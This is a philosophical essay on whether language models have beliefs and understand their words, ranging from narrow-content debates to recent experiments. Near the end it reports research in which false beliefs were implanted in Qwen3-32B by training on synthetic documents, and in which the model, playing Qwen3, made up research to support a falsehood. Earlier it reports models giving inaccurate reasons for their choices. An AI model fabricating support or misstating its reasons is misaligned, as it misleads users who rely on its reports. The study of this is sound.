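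If the system had such a content, people couldn't translate it, because no human sentence would mean the same. They might instead look for the closest content of their own, as a description can capture part of what a painting shows. Or they might adopt the system's category by introducing a word, "gloobish", for whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever think that defining the word as "whatever makes the light flash" would achieve little, since people could already say that. They would need "gloobish" to mean the property itself, as the patient's word "arthritis" means arthritis although he can't define it. People would then defer to the AI system as the patient defers to the doctor. It is unclear whether this would work, because deferring to someone may involve regarding them as knowing more about the subject, and the system might not know anything.

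The community-norm argument applies only to beliefs that a sentence in some human language can express. If a model had other beliefs, anyone relying on the argument would miss them, and would misdescribe any that the model put into English. Chalmers allows for such beliefs in his proposal for thought logs, which might need new notation for propositions that no human language can express.

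## Does the model's own grasp of its words match what they publicly mean?

When a hiker and a model both write that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the norms of English determine what their sentences mean, but not what either of them believes. The model might have learned something about heat and pressure, or only which words writers tend to put together. If it has learned only about words, premise 2 of the community-norm argument is false on its demanding reading, which requires the model to grasp what its sentences mean.

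### One report, two conceptions

In "Social Content and Psychological Content" (1988), Brian Loar gave a reason to expect public language not to capture this difference. He argued that a report of the form "she believes that…" gives a belief's social content, which depends on what the words mean in the community. A belief's psychological content is how the believer conceives things, and Loar held that this is what explains her behaviour.

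One of Loar's cases, which *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind* (Davies, 2009) examines at length, changes Kripke's story about Pierre. In Loar's version, Pierre sees only a picturesque part of London, so he says "London is pretty" as well as "Londres est jolie", still without realising that they are the same city. An English speaker would report both beliefs in the same words, but they lead Pierre to different conclusions. He might think that Buckingham Palace is in Londres and not in London, and set off for the station to see it. General words can produce the same result. Loar's Paul knows a good deal about "chats" and about "cats" without realising that the French and English words refer to the same animals.

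Different belief reports can also describe the same way of thinking. Burge's patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. English speakers need a new word, such as "tharthritis", to report what he would believe in a community that used "arthritis" more broadly. Loar accepted this. But the patient thinks of his problem in the same way in either community, and as Davies points out, he would rub ointment on his thigh in both.

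When we say that a model believes the mountain sentence, we could likewise be attributing to it a conception of water or a conception of how people use "water" in text. The two are hard to tell apart because most people who write about boiling water are right about it. The difference would show where writers are mistaken or silent. For example, many cooks believe that a pinch of salt makes water boil sooner. A model that had learned only how people write would tend to repeat this, while one that had learned something about water might not. A capable assistant may well have both conceptions, since predicting text includes predicting what mistaken people will write.

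The step from Pierre to the model is open to doubt because Pierre has both conceptions himself. His surprise when he learns that Londres is London will be good evidence that he had two. A hiker and a model are separate thinkers, so neither can make that discovery for the other. Davies recounts that Derk Pereboom raised a similar doubt in 1995 about using such cases to show that Burge's patient and his doctor have different concepts of arthritis.

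In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt objects to the idea that one belief can have both kinds of content. Pitt imagines a different Paul, who thinks that some of the cats in his area are giant salamanders in disguise. He sees one of these and mutters, "There's that cat again." His aunt Lydia reports that he believes there is a cat in the neighbours' yard. If her report is literally true, Paul's one belief is both that a feline mammal is in the yard and that a feline amphibian is. Pitt finds this implausible and concludes that reports like Lydia's can be natural and useful without being literally true.

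The disagreement matters for premise 3, which allows such reports. If Loar is right, we can truly say that the model believes the mountain sentence and still know little about how it conceives of water. If Pitt is right, the report may be only a convenience whenever the model's conception differs from the public meaning.

### What a word does for the thinker

In 1986 Ned Block proposed that narrow content, a thinker's own conception, consists in conceptual role. The conceptual role of a word or state is the pattern of inferences and uses that connects it to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an unknown symbol, ∗, in someone's thinking.

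1. If she believes P and believes Q, she is likely to believe P ∗ Q.
2. If she believes P ∗ Q, she is likely to believe P.
3. If she believes P ∗ Q, she is likely to believe Q.

Someone whose symbol works like this seems to mean "and" by it. The rules involve nothing outside her, so any duplicate of her would have a symbol with the same role.

For "boils", the pattern would run from beliefs about altitude to beliefs about air pressure, then to the temperature of the pot, and finally to a decision about when to take the beans off. It would be reasonable to say that a model's states concerned boiling if they had these connections, but not if they connected "boils" only with words that often appear near it. Finding a state that stands for water would not settle this. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans"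 or "Don't kill humans".

Block himself saw that conceptual role could make meaning extremely holistic, because if every inference counts, every new belief changes the meaning of every word. A hiker who learned how pressure cookers work would no longer mean quite the same thing by "water", and a developer who updated a model with last week's news would change the meaning of every word it uses. One reply is that conceptual roles can be more or less alike, so a hiker and a chemist share a conception of water to the extent that they draw the same conclusions about it. This is a sensible way to compare people with models, but it means giving up on a yes-or-no answer to whether a model means by "water" what people mean.

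Block also asked whether a pattern of inferences is really content. Content should determine what would make a belief true, and the pattern alone doesn't. The two models with identical weights make exactly the same inferences, though one writes about H₂O and the other about XYZ. The pattern also doesn't show which inferences are mistakes. If a cook always infers that a fast boil is hotter than a gentle one, that inference is part of how she uses "boil", even though it is an error about boiling.

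### From surroundings to wide content

In 1987 Jerry Fodor brought the surroundings back in. He took narrow content to be a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that gives one output for each input. The input is the thinker's surroundings and the output is the wide content of her thought. For the mountain sentence:

f(c) = the proposition that S(c) boils at a lower temperature on a mountain

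Here c is a set of surroundings, and S(c) is the clear liquid that fills the lakes there. The surroundings in which the thinker learned the word matter most, because a traveller's "water" doesn't start referring to a different liquid as soon as she lands on Twin Earth. For a language model, the relevant surroundings are presumably those of the people who wrote its training text.

The table gives f for duplicate models on three planets. The lakes on the third planet contain another imaginary liquid, QRS, which boils at the same temperature at every altitude. Writers there have never checked this, and they have written exactly what writers on Earth wrote.

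| Origin of the training text | Liquid, S(c) | Wide content, f(c) | True there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | H₂O | H₂O boils at a lower temperature on a mountain | Yes |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ boils at a lower temperature on a mountain | Yes |
| Third planet | QRS | QRS boils at a lower temperature on a mountain | No |

All three models share Fodor's function, which pairs each planet with a wide content. The function is neither true nor false, which makes it an odd sort of content. The last column avoids this problem because it gives a truth value for every set of surroundings. Philosophers call this pattern a diagonal proposition. It is roughly the claim that the clear liquid in the lakes around here, whatever it is, boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. All three models share that claim, and it is false for the third.

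Chalmers gets a similar result without first working out wide contents. He asks which scenarios, or ways the world could turn out to be, fit a given thought. A scenario fits if the thought is true on the supposition that the scenario is actual. If the lakes turn out to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ, and it still boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The thought about boiling therefore fits the Earth and Twin Earth scenarios but not the third planet's. The thought that water is H₂O fits only the Earth scenario.

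Anyone can try this method on a chatbot by describing a scenario and asking what follows. Standard cases such as Twin Earth would show little, because philosophers have written so much about them that a model could repeat their verdicts. Scenarios that nobody has discussed would be a better test.

Fodor's function also needs a limit on which surroundings count. Block and Robert Stalnaker pointed out in 1999 that the same mental symbol could mean "water is wet" in one mind and "dogs have fur" in another. To exclude such cases, one might require the symbol to keep its meaning from one set of surroundings to the next. Wide content varies between Earth and Twin Earth, so the symbol would have to keep its narrow content, which the function was supposed to explain.

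This problem is worse for a model trained only on text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* describes an imaginary community whose texts have the same statistical patterns as English but completely different meanings. A person's senses would rule out most of these alternative meanings, because she connects "water" with a certain look, taste and feel. The model has no such connections, so its internal state would fit that community as well as ours. Its narrow content would then be little more than the claim that some unspecified things are related in a certain pattern. But probably no other subject has exactly the structure of everything people have written about rivers, kettles, rain and soup.

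### Two identical thoughts about Kit

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued in a 2018 book that no useful kind of narrow content exists. In *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they require only that a content determine whether a thought is true relative to an index, which is a list of circumstances such as a possible world, a thinker and a time. The list has to include the thinker because two duplicates in identical offices can both think "I am in room 250" when only one of them is.

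Their main example is Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. Each half thinks "Kit is human", but the thought in the left half is about a person standing on his left, and the thought in the right half is about a wax replica on his right. The thoughts are internally alike, so they must have the same narrow content. They also share a world, a thinker and a time, yet only the thought about the person is true, so their narrow content can't settle whether they are true. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that adding more circumstances to this list only allows new counterexamples, unless the list includes the thought itself, and they think including it leads to an unattractive form of relativism.

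No one has a brain like Mirror Man's, but chatbots come close. Suppose two users send the same model the same message at the same moment: "Kit is in the hall, wearing a coat. Is Kit human?" The model performs the same computation for both and answers that Kit is human. The first user's Kit is a cousin, and the second user's is a waxwork. If a single thinker gave both answers, it had two internally identical thoughts, one true and one false.

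One reply, made by Anandi Hattiangadi about Mirror Man, is to count two thinkers. This seems forced for a man with one head but quite natural for two conversations that exchange no information. The encyclopedia notes that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have further examples that this reply doesn't answer. Another reply is that they define narrow content too strictly. Bourget and Mendelovici argue in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* that the real dispute is about whether factors inside the thinker determine content, and those factors could include which particular thought it is. Exact duplicates then need not share all their contents. Sawyer (2020) adds in *The nature of content* that many of the book's arguments don't separate thoughts like "I am in room 250", which depend on who is thinking them, from thoughts that don't.

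The looser definition is enough for judging a model's grasp of its words. A critic may suspect that the model knows only which words go together. That suspicion is about what the model's internal states do, so it doesn't depend on whether exact duplicates would share every thought, or on whether philosophers keep the term "narrow content".

### What the octopus was supposed to get wrong

Bender and Koller distinguished form, the observable marks and sounds of a language, from meaning, the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate. They argued that nothing can learn meaning from form alone. They illustrated this with an imagined octopus that learns to answer two castaways by tapping their telegraph cable, and so receives only form.

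Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would manage small talk but be no use in a new situation, such as when a castaway faces an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. When they gave a similar plea to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, its replies didn't help. Similarly, they claimed that a system trained on a huge number of Java programs, with no record of what any of them did, could not be expected to work out a program's output.

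Models have outperformed the prediction about the castaways. The first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, accepted only text but could already give workable advice about bears and catapults. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Many systems can now also process images, run the code they write and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, use feedback from the world to change what they do next.

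A defender of the octopus argument can reply that language models never learned from form alone, because their training text includes programs next to their outputs and posttraining adds human judgments. That is a fair point about the Java example, but it makes the octopus a poor guide to real models, which learned from text that people actually write. And if the octopus would fail to understand coconuts however well it replied, then its trouble with the catapult was not evidence that it lacked understanding, and the argument depends entirely on the claim that meaning requires something other than form.

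Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged that claim in 2022, as Millière and Buckner recount. The terms "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though neither has a clear referent in the world. Piantadosi and Hill concluded that these terms get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, which is called their conceptual role. People use their concepts when they write, so text is rich evidence of those roles, and a model could learn them without encountering the things people write about.

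The examples show that a single concept can do without a referent, but not that a whole system of concepts can. People understand "perpetual motion machine" partly because they know about machines and have seen things move. Conceptual roles in Block's theory also run from the senses to behaviour, and Millière and Buckner note that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. This objection has less weight against an assistant that can read a thermometer in a photograph and order more fuel. Millière and Buckner also raise a doubt that applies to all models, about whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferences or only imitate them.

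Titus (2024) takes the latter view and argues that sensitivity to the statistics of words explains models' behavior better than sensitivity to meaning does. This is plausible for some failures, such as when models gave the stock answer to a riddle after someone had changed the facts. Successes are harder to assess because the statistics of text reflect what the text means, so a model that responded only to statistics would often write the same thing as one that responded to meaning. The best evidence would come from questions where familiar wording suggests the wrong answer. If a model reliably answered new questions of this kind correctly, it would be hard to explain why without saying that it responded to their meaning.

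Baggio and Murphy think that Mandelkern and Linzen's account fits only a narrow class of expressions, and their own internalist reply centres on the speaker's concepts. Internalists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky see reference as something people do with words, by drawing on concepts in their own minds. Chomsky observed that one can call London ugly, unhappy and polluted, and suggest rebuilding it a hundred miles away. It is hard to find a single object that fits all of this. Speakers manage because their concept of London covers buildings, people and air, and lets them move between these within a sentence. If that is right, a model would need a similarly structured concept to use the word "London" as people do, and the word's history doesn't provide one. A model shows some sign of having such a concept if it can explain that "unhappy" describes the residents and "polluted" describes the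 air.

### Understanding as a public skill

Another response to the octopus, inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), is to deny that understanding is a hidden inner state. Wittgenstein described a pupil learning to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, believing that this is the same rule. Whatever picture or feeling went with the earlier answers, it didn't amount to understanding the rule as the teacher meant it. Teachers judge understanding by what pupils go on to do. If understanding a word is likewise the ability to use it properly among other speakers, then a model that can explain, apply and correct claims about boiling water understands "boils".

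People who hold this view sometimes cite Wittgenstein's beetle. In his thought experiment, everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's. The contents make no difference to the public meaning of the word. But the story is about private sensations, whereas engineers can inspect a model's internal states. If they found a store of ready-made replies, most people would reconsider whether the model understood, however skilfully it had talked. The pupil's case raises the same worry, because correct answers up to 1000 were compatible with having learned a different rule.

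Christoph Durt also starts from language use but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Fuchs and Froese hold that much of meaning lies in common patterns of use, which is why models can write so well without a human writer's mental capacities. But written words are only part of how people use language. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt calls the surrounding text "co-text" to distinguish it from the wider context of situations, purposes and shared activities. Wittgenstein's "use" included all of these. A baby who knows no words can already make some sense of what the people around her are doing, which helps her learn what their words mean.

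Durt tests the distinction on an example from the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has picked up some of the word's meaning. Manning thinks models learn meanings from such connections too. Durt replies that the connection helps people only because they already know what "Indian" and "oboe" mean. A person who knew only which words occur near which would be like someone who had memorised the patterns in a Chinese book without knowing any Chinese.

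According to Durt, even a camera and motors would give a model only more co-text, since it would receive only data related to other data. This argument seems to rule out human understanding too. A human brain receives only electrical signals from its nerves, which resemble an oboe no more than numbers do, yet people understand the word "oboe". Durt's remarks about the baby are more persuasive. Things matter to the baby before she can name them, while a model has no use for a hot drink. It is still unclear why learning a word in a different order should prevent anyone from understanding it. Durt does accept that processing co-text can make up for a great deal of missing context, and rejects the view that models are mere parrots.

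### What partial understanding would be

Manning's example also shows that people can understand a word in part. Someone who has read about the shehnai may know that it has a reed but fail to recognise its sound, while a wedding guest who has heard it all her life may recognise it but know nothing about reeds. Understanding a word involves several abilities, including drawing conclusions, recognising examples, explaining, acting on what one has heard and noticing mistakes. Someone who partially understands a word has only some of these abilities, or has them only in familiar situations.

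A model may have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. A hiker who can explain why beans cook slowly at 3,000 metres will almost certainly know to cook her own for longer, so her explanation is evidence that she has many related abilities. A model might give a better explanation but fail to allow for the altitude when it plans a meal. If so, its explanation is weaker evidence of its other abilities than hers is, and each ability needs to be tested separately.

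An incomplete grasp of a word's public meaning does not by itself prevent speakers from having the beliefs they use the word to express. People report temperatures every day, but very few could define a degree Celsius, which since 2019 has depended on a fixed value for the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. Their statements are still about degrees Celsius, and nobody denies that they believe what they say. If believing a sentence required a full grasp of its public meaning, people would have hardly any of the beliefs they express.

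Some grasp of a word's meaning is necessary, though. A man who thought that arthritis was a kind of boat would not believe that he had arthritis in his thigh, even if he said so. There is no agreed minimum, and it may differ from word to word. A model that can work out what a lower boiling point means for cooking beans, fuel use and pressure cookers more plausibly meets the minimum for "boils" than one that can only complete a sentence about boiling.

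Even if a model met the minimum, a report of what it believes about boiling water would be a far weaker guide to how it conceives of it than the same report about a neighbour. People have similar bodies and have handled similar kettles, so someone who learns what a neighbour believes about boiling water can usually guess how she conceives of it.

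## Do attributed beliefs predict what models do, and whose beliefs are they?

People attribute beliefs to one another largely because it helps them predict each other's behavior. If we know that a hiker believes water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, we can guess that she will pack extra fuel, even if we don't know how she pictures boiling. Researchers can likewise test whether a model has a belief by checking whether it behaves as a believer would. Interpretationists hold that having a belief consists entirely in passing this kind of test well enough.

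### A pattern in behaviour

In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds a bold conjecture in the writings of the interpretationists Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, namely that there is no gap between our best judgements of what someone believes and wants and the truth. The best judgements are those of an ideal interpreter, an idealised human who can discover exactly what the subject believes and desires. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave a version that is easier to apply, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

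A lot depends on what counts as "well enough". We could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but gravity is at least as simple an explanation and makes better predictions. Lederman and Mahowald contrast the apple with a person buying a cup of coffee. Describing her cells would be far more complicated than saying "she wants coffee and thinks this shop sells it", and it wouldn't improve the predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Interpretationists therefore attribute beliefs to people but not to apples.

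According to the community-norm argument, a model that uses a sentence correctly has the belief the sentence expresses. Interpretationists attribute beliefs based on everything a system does, not only what it says. For Dennett, a dog barking up at a tree can believe that the cat is there without saying anything. An interpretationist would doubt that a model believed the mountain sentence if it wrote the sentence perfectly but planned every meal at 3,000 metres as if it were at sea level.

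Interpretationists also don't need premise 3 of the community-norm argument, which presumes that the speaker is sincere. They can instead compare hypotheses about what the speaker believes and wants. Suppose a user asks a model to play a flat-earther, and the model gives a flat-earth speech. If it believes that the Earth is round and wants to do as the user asks, it should go back to ordinary astronomy when the game ends, whereas if it believes that the Earth is flat, it should keep saying so. The disadvantage of this approach is that one correct sentence is very little evidence of belief.

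### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald think that some of what models write is hard to explain unless the models have beliefs and intentions. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet in defence of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But probably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier text, as a name on a photocopy does. They call the difficulty of explaining how such new names refer the novel reference problem.

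They considered whether some person's intentions could supply the reference instead.

- The people who rated answers during posttraining might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without posttraining could do the task too.
- The developers might supply it through a general intention, as the maker of a precise thermometer does for temperatures nobody has ever thought about. But then, as with Koch's appeal to design, an identical model built for another purpose would fail to refer.
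- The user might intend the new name to stand for whoever fits the description. But if a random word generator happened to produce the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader might supply it by understanding the text. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but a reader could understand a sentence that the wind had blown into the sand equally well, and that sentence means nothing.

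The simpler hypothesis is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This hypothesis also predicts how the model would answer further questions, such as where Marion Starlight was born. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They give no success rates and mostly assume that models can do such tasks reliably.

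It isn't clear, though, that GPT-4 had chosen anyone when it began. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot playing twenty questions need not have settled on an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. The pamphlet in GPT-4's description sounds more like *What Is the Third Estate?*, by the Abbé Sieyès, than anything by Robespierre. GPT-4 may have made a mistake about Robespierre, or it may not yet have settled on him. One could test this by stopping the model after the pamphlet and having it finish the description many times. If some versions ended with an execution and others with an old man dying in 1836, as Sieyès did, the model had no settled intention at that point. Models that reason in writing can record their choice first, which makes the intention much easier to check.

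### Dispositions that hold still

Eric Schwitzgebel also defines belief by surface features, but without appealing to an interpreter. On his view, to believe something is to match, closely enough, the dispositions that people associate with believing it. These include dispositions to act and speak in certain ways, draw certain conclusions and have certain experiences, such as surprise when the belief turns out false. He uses "belief*" for a state that fits the dispositions for behaviour and reasoning, whether or not its owner feels anything. A model could believe* the mountain sentence without being able to feel surprise. The match can also be partial, so whether a model believes something need not have a yes-or-no answer.

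Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) doubted that models' dispositions were stable enough for this. They argued that models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for internal representations, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether models have robust dispositions to act. If a small change of wording leads a model to recommend extra cooking time to one hiker and not to another, it is hard to say which disposition the model has.

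People are also inconsistent. They accept a risk described one way and refuse the same risk described another way, and we still credit them with beliefs. Whether models have beliefs therefore depends on how much inconsistency is compatible with having a belief, and on whether models stay within that limit.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, every answer that depends on that belief should reflect the same degree. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas.

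| Area | What the model had to judge |
|---|---|
| Kidney-disease screening | Whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease |
| Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles | Whether a certain player is secretly a werewolf, given the game so far |
| Social science | Which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average result |

Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision. One was a plain question, such as whether to recommend screening, and the other twelve presented four decisions in three ways each. For one decision, Smolin and Wilder first told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent. In the second version, they said that missing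 a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. In the third, they described a bet that would gain nine points if the patient had the disease and lose one point if not. Someone who cares only about the average result should switch from no to yes at a probability of 10 per cent in all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, z, stood for the model's degree of belief about each case. They linked it to each yes-or-no decision with this formula:

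logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 per cent and negative below that. Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. A larger β makes the decision depend more sharply on z. Together, α and β set the threshold, the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely.

Two invented models both have a screening threshold of 10 per cent. The first has α = 6.6 and β = 3, and the second has α = 1.1 and β = 0.5. If the first model's degree of belief that a patient is ill is 20 per cent, logit(z) is about −1.39, so the right-hand side is 6.6 − 4.17 = 2.43, which corresponds to a 92 per cent chance of recommending screening.

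| Degree of belief, z | Chance that the first model says yes | Chance that the second model says yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 41% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 92% | 60% |

Someone who knew z could predict the first model's decisions fairly well, but could predict the second model's decisions little better than by guessing. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models behaved more like the first and weak ones more like the second.

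The formula is deliberately simple, because a single number with no restrictions on its use could encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder required each decision to become steadily more likely as z rose, a condition taken from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), by Khurram Yamin and colleagues. Yamin and colleagues also required a belief to contain all the relevant information that the decision draws on. If a model's decision gave someone who already knew z a further clue to whether the patient was ill, the model would be acting on information that its supposed belief left out. Smolin and Wilder found only small violations of this second condition in the most capable models.

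They fitted the formula to most of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each new case, they estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three areas. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible curve made no detectable difference.

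In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used the formula to predict kinds of decisions it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three ways of wording a decision and tested it on the third, or fitted it to two areas and tested it on the remaining one, or did both at once. Predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. The weaker models' thresholds also changed with the wording. These models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, but the strongest model hardly showed this pattern.

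One result bears directly on premise 3, the step from what a model says to what it believes. For the best models in these tasks, a single answer, the probability stated as a number, had over 90 per cent as much power to predict the model's decisions as all the other answers combined. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

### Would a risk calculator pass?

A hospital could build a calculator that turned a patient's age and blood pressure into a probability and compared that probability with whatever threshold a doctor typed in. A single number would determine all its decisions, so it would do extremely well on the kidney cases. Hardly anyone would say that it believed the patient was ill. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief.

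An interpretationist can answer that the calculator is like the apple. Its formula is short, and anyone who knows it can predict everything the calculator does without mentioning beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald cite the computer scientist John McCarthy, who argued similarly in 1979 that attributing beliefs to thermostats is straightforward but not very useful, because we already understand how they work. No short formula predicts what a large language model will do with a patient, a game of Werewolf and a survey experiment, but the hypothesis that it has a degree of belief predicts its behavior reasonably well in all three. That makes the results on new wordings and new areas more impressive than the high scores on familiar ones. But this reply makes belief depend partly on how well people understand the machine. It would be odd if a model stopped having beliefs because engineers found a short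 description of how it makes these decisions.

The hidden number may be an opinion formed on the spot rather than a lasting belief. The models read each patient's details and reasoned in writing before every answer, so they may have worked out the probability afresh each of the sixteen times. A doctor who had never met the patient would also have to work it out, and we would still say that she ended up with an opinion. But this differs from a belief that someone has held for years, such as that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Smolin and Wilder tested judgements about uncertain matters in one-off decisions, often with the goals stated in the question. They didn't test whether a model keeps taking a belief into account throughout a long task, or what goals it has when nobody has given it any.

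### The reasons a model gives

A model might report its opinion of a drug accurately but be wrong about why it prefers that drug. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four fairly small models choose between two options. In one example, the options were two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could stick to the treatment, and neither drug was better on every attribute. The model had to choose the drug that would help patients most over five years and name the attribute that had mattered most in its choice.

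From each model's choices on 400 problems, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute. On 100 new problems, these weights predicted the models' choices 80.4 per cent of the time. But the attribute the models named as their reason matched the one indicated by their weights only 61.0 per cent of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the packaging's symmetry, the models almost never named it.

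Some of the mismatch arises when two attributes, such as efficacy and safety, matter almost equally, so that either answer is reasonable. In the quarter of cases where the two most important attributes were closest, the models' answers differed from the estimate 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent where one clearly stood out. To test which answer was more accurate, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated weight changed the model's choice in 59 per cent of these cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36 per cent. The estimated reason was usually the better explanation of the choice, though the stated reason often mattered as well.

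People make mistakes of this kind too. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Their mistake doesn't show that they had no opinion about the stockings. Likewise, a user may have good grounds for thinking that a model believes one drug is better, but much weaker grounds for accepting the model's explanation of why it believes this.

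### The network, the conversation and the character

All these experiments attribute beliefs to "the model", which can mean the network with its fixed weights, the assistant that a user talks to, or a particular conversation. If the same network outputs that a patient is probably healthy to one user and that she is probably ill to another, the meaning we choose affects whether we count one inconsistent believer or two consistent ones.

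Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute over real belief by asking about quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, whatever else is true of it. Chalmers thinks that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation. He argues that this entity is neither the abstract model nor the hardware that runs it, because the same weights serve a vast number of conversations at once and a company may process one user's successive messages on different machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the entity to an online shopping cart, which stays the same cart while the shopper browses even though no single computer holds it.

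Treating each conversation as a separate quasi-believer works when two users each ask the same model whether Kit is human, one meaning a cousin and the other a waxwork. Neither quasi-believer contradicts itself. It is less clear what happens when a user regenerates a reply, because the conversation splits into two that continue the original equally well. It also seems unnecessary to count a million separate believers who all think that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain when they all got this belief from the same weights.

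Smolin and Wilder measured how much of a model's opinion comes from the weights and how much from the conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Which piece of reasoning an answer followed typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case, so the opinions didn't come only from the weights and the case. For instance, answers might cluster around 10 per cent after one piece of reasoning and around 20 per cent after another. Answers that followed a different piece of reasoning from the decision still helped predict it, but answers that followed the same one generally helped more, sometimes a great deal more.

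Conversations that share the same weights tend to have similar opinions, which diverge as the model thinks. It makes sense to credit a belief about an uncertain matter, such as a patient's kidneys, to the conversation. Almost every conversation would give the same answer on a settled matter such as boiling water, so little is lost by crediting that belief to the network.

Characters complicate this division. A user can ask a model to write a debate between a flat-earther and an astronomer, which puts two opposed sets of opinions in one conversation. The assistant is also partly a character, shaped by posttraining, so denying that the debaters have beliefs because they are invented, like characters in a novel, could also count against the assistant having beliefs. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the assistant in three open models derives from a blend of many types of character, and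 that models can drift away from it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, leaves open whether a model has any agency beyond the assistant character. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026) approach the question of who holds the beliefs through persona vectors, patterns in a network's internal activations that go with particular character traits. They are among several philosophers who consider whether the believer might instead be the model for as long as it plays a certain character.

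### What Qwen3 thinks Qwen3 believes

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports an experiment that tried to separate the Qwen3 character from the network that produces it, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. The first hypothesis is that the network predicts what the character would say, including mistakes that the network itself could avoid. The second is that there is nothing separate behind the character, and the network uses everything it knows to pursue what Qwen3 cares about.

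The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 holds a false belief, and trained the model on them. One set said that Qwen3 denies that a certain group of enzymes needs lipoic acid, although it does. Every document also stated the true fact. The method adapts a technique others use to implant false facts. In an instruction placed before the conversation, the researchers then told the model either that it was Qwen3 or that it was Claude, and asked it about the enzymes.

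If the network predicts its character, it should make the mistake as Qwen3 and avoid it as Claude. This happened to some extent. In one pair of answers, which the researchers picked for being extreme, the model wrote as Qwen3 that the enzymes work without lipoic acid and made up recent research to support this. As Claude, it wrote that they can't. It made the mistake most often when told outright to play Qwen3. When the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training on them, the model attributed the false belief to Qwen3 but didn't make the mistake itself.

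The model was also less willing to adopt false beliefs that could hurt someone. For example, it mostly resisted the idea that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only at industrial temperatures. If the network were only predicting a character that makes mistakes, the danger shouldn't have made much difference. Discussing a similar example, one commenter on *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* suggested that training may have suppressed dangerous statements whichever character the model is playing. The researchers had thought a much stronger effect was plausible, and they concluded that the model is mostly just Qwen3. They also allow that "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to act the part, in which case the mistakes would come from following that instruction and wouldn't reveal what the underlying network is like.

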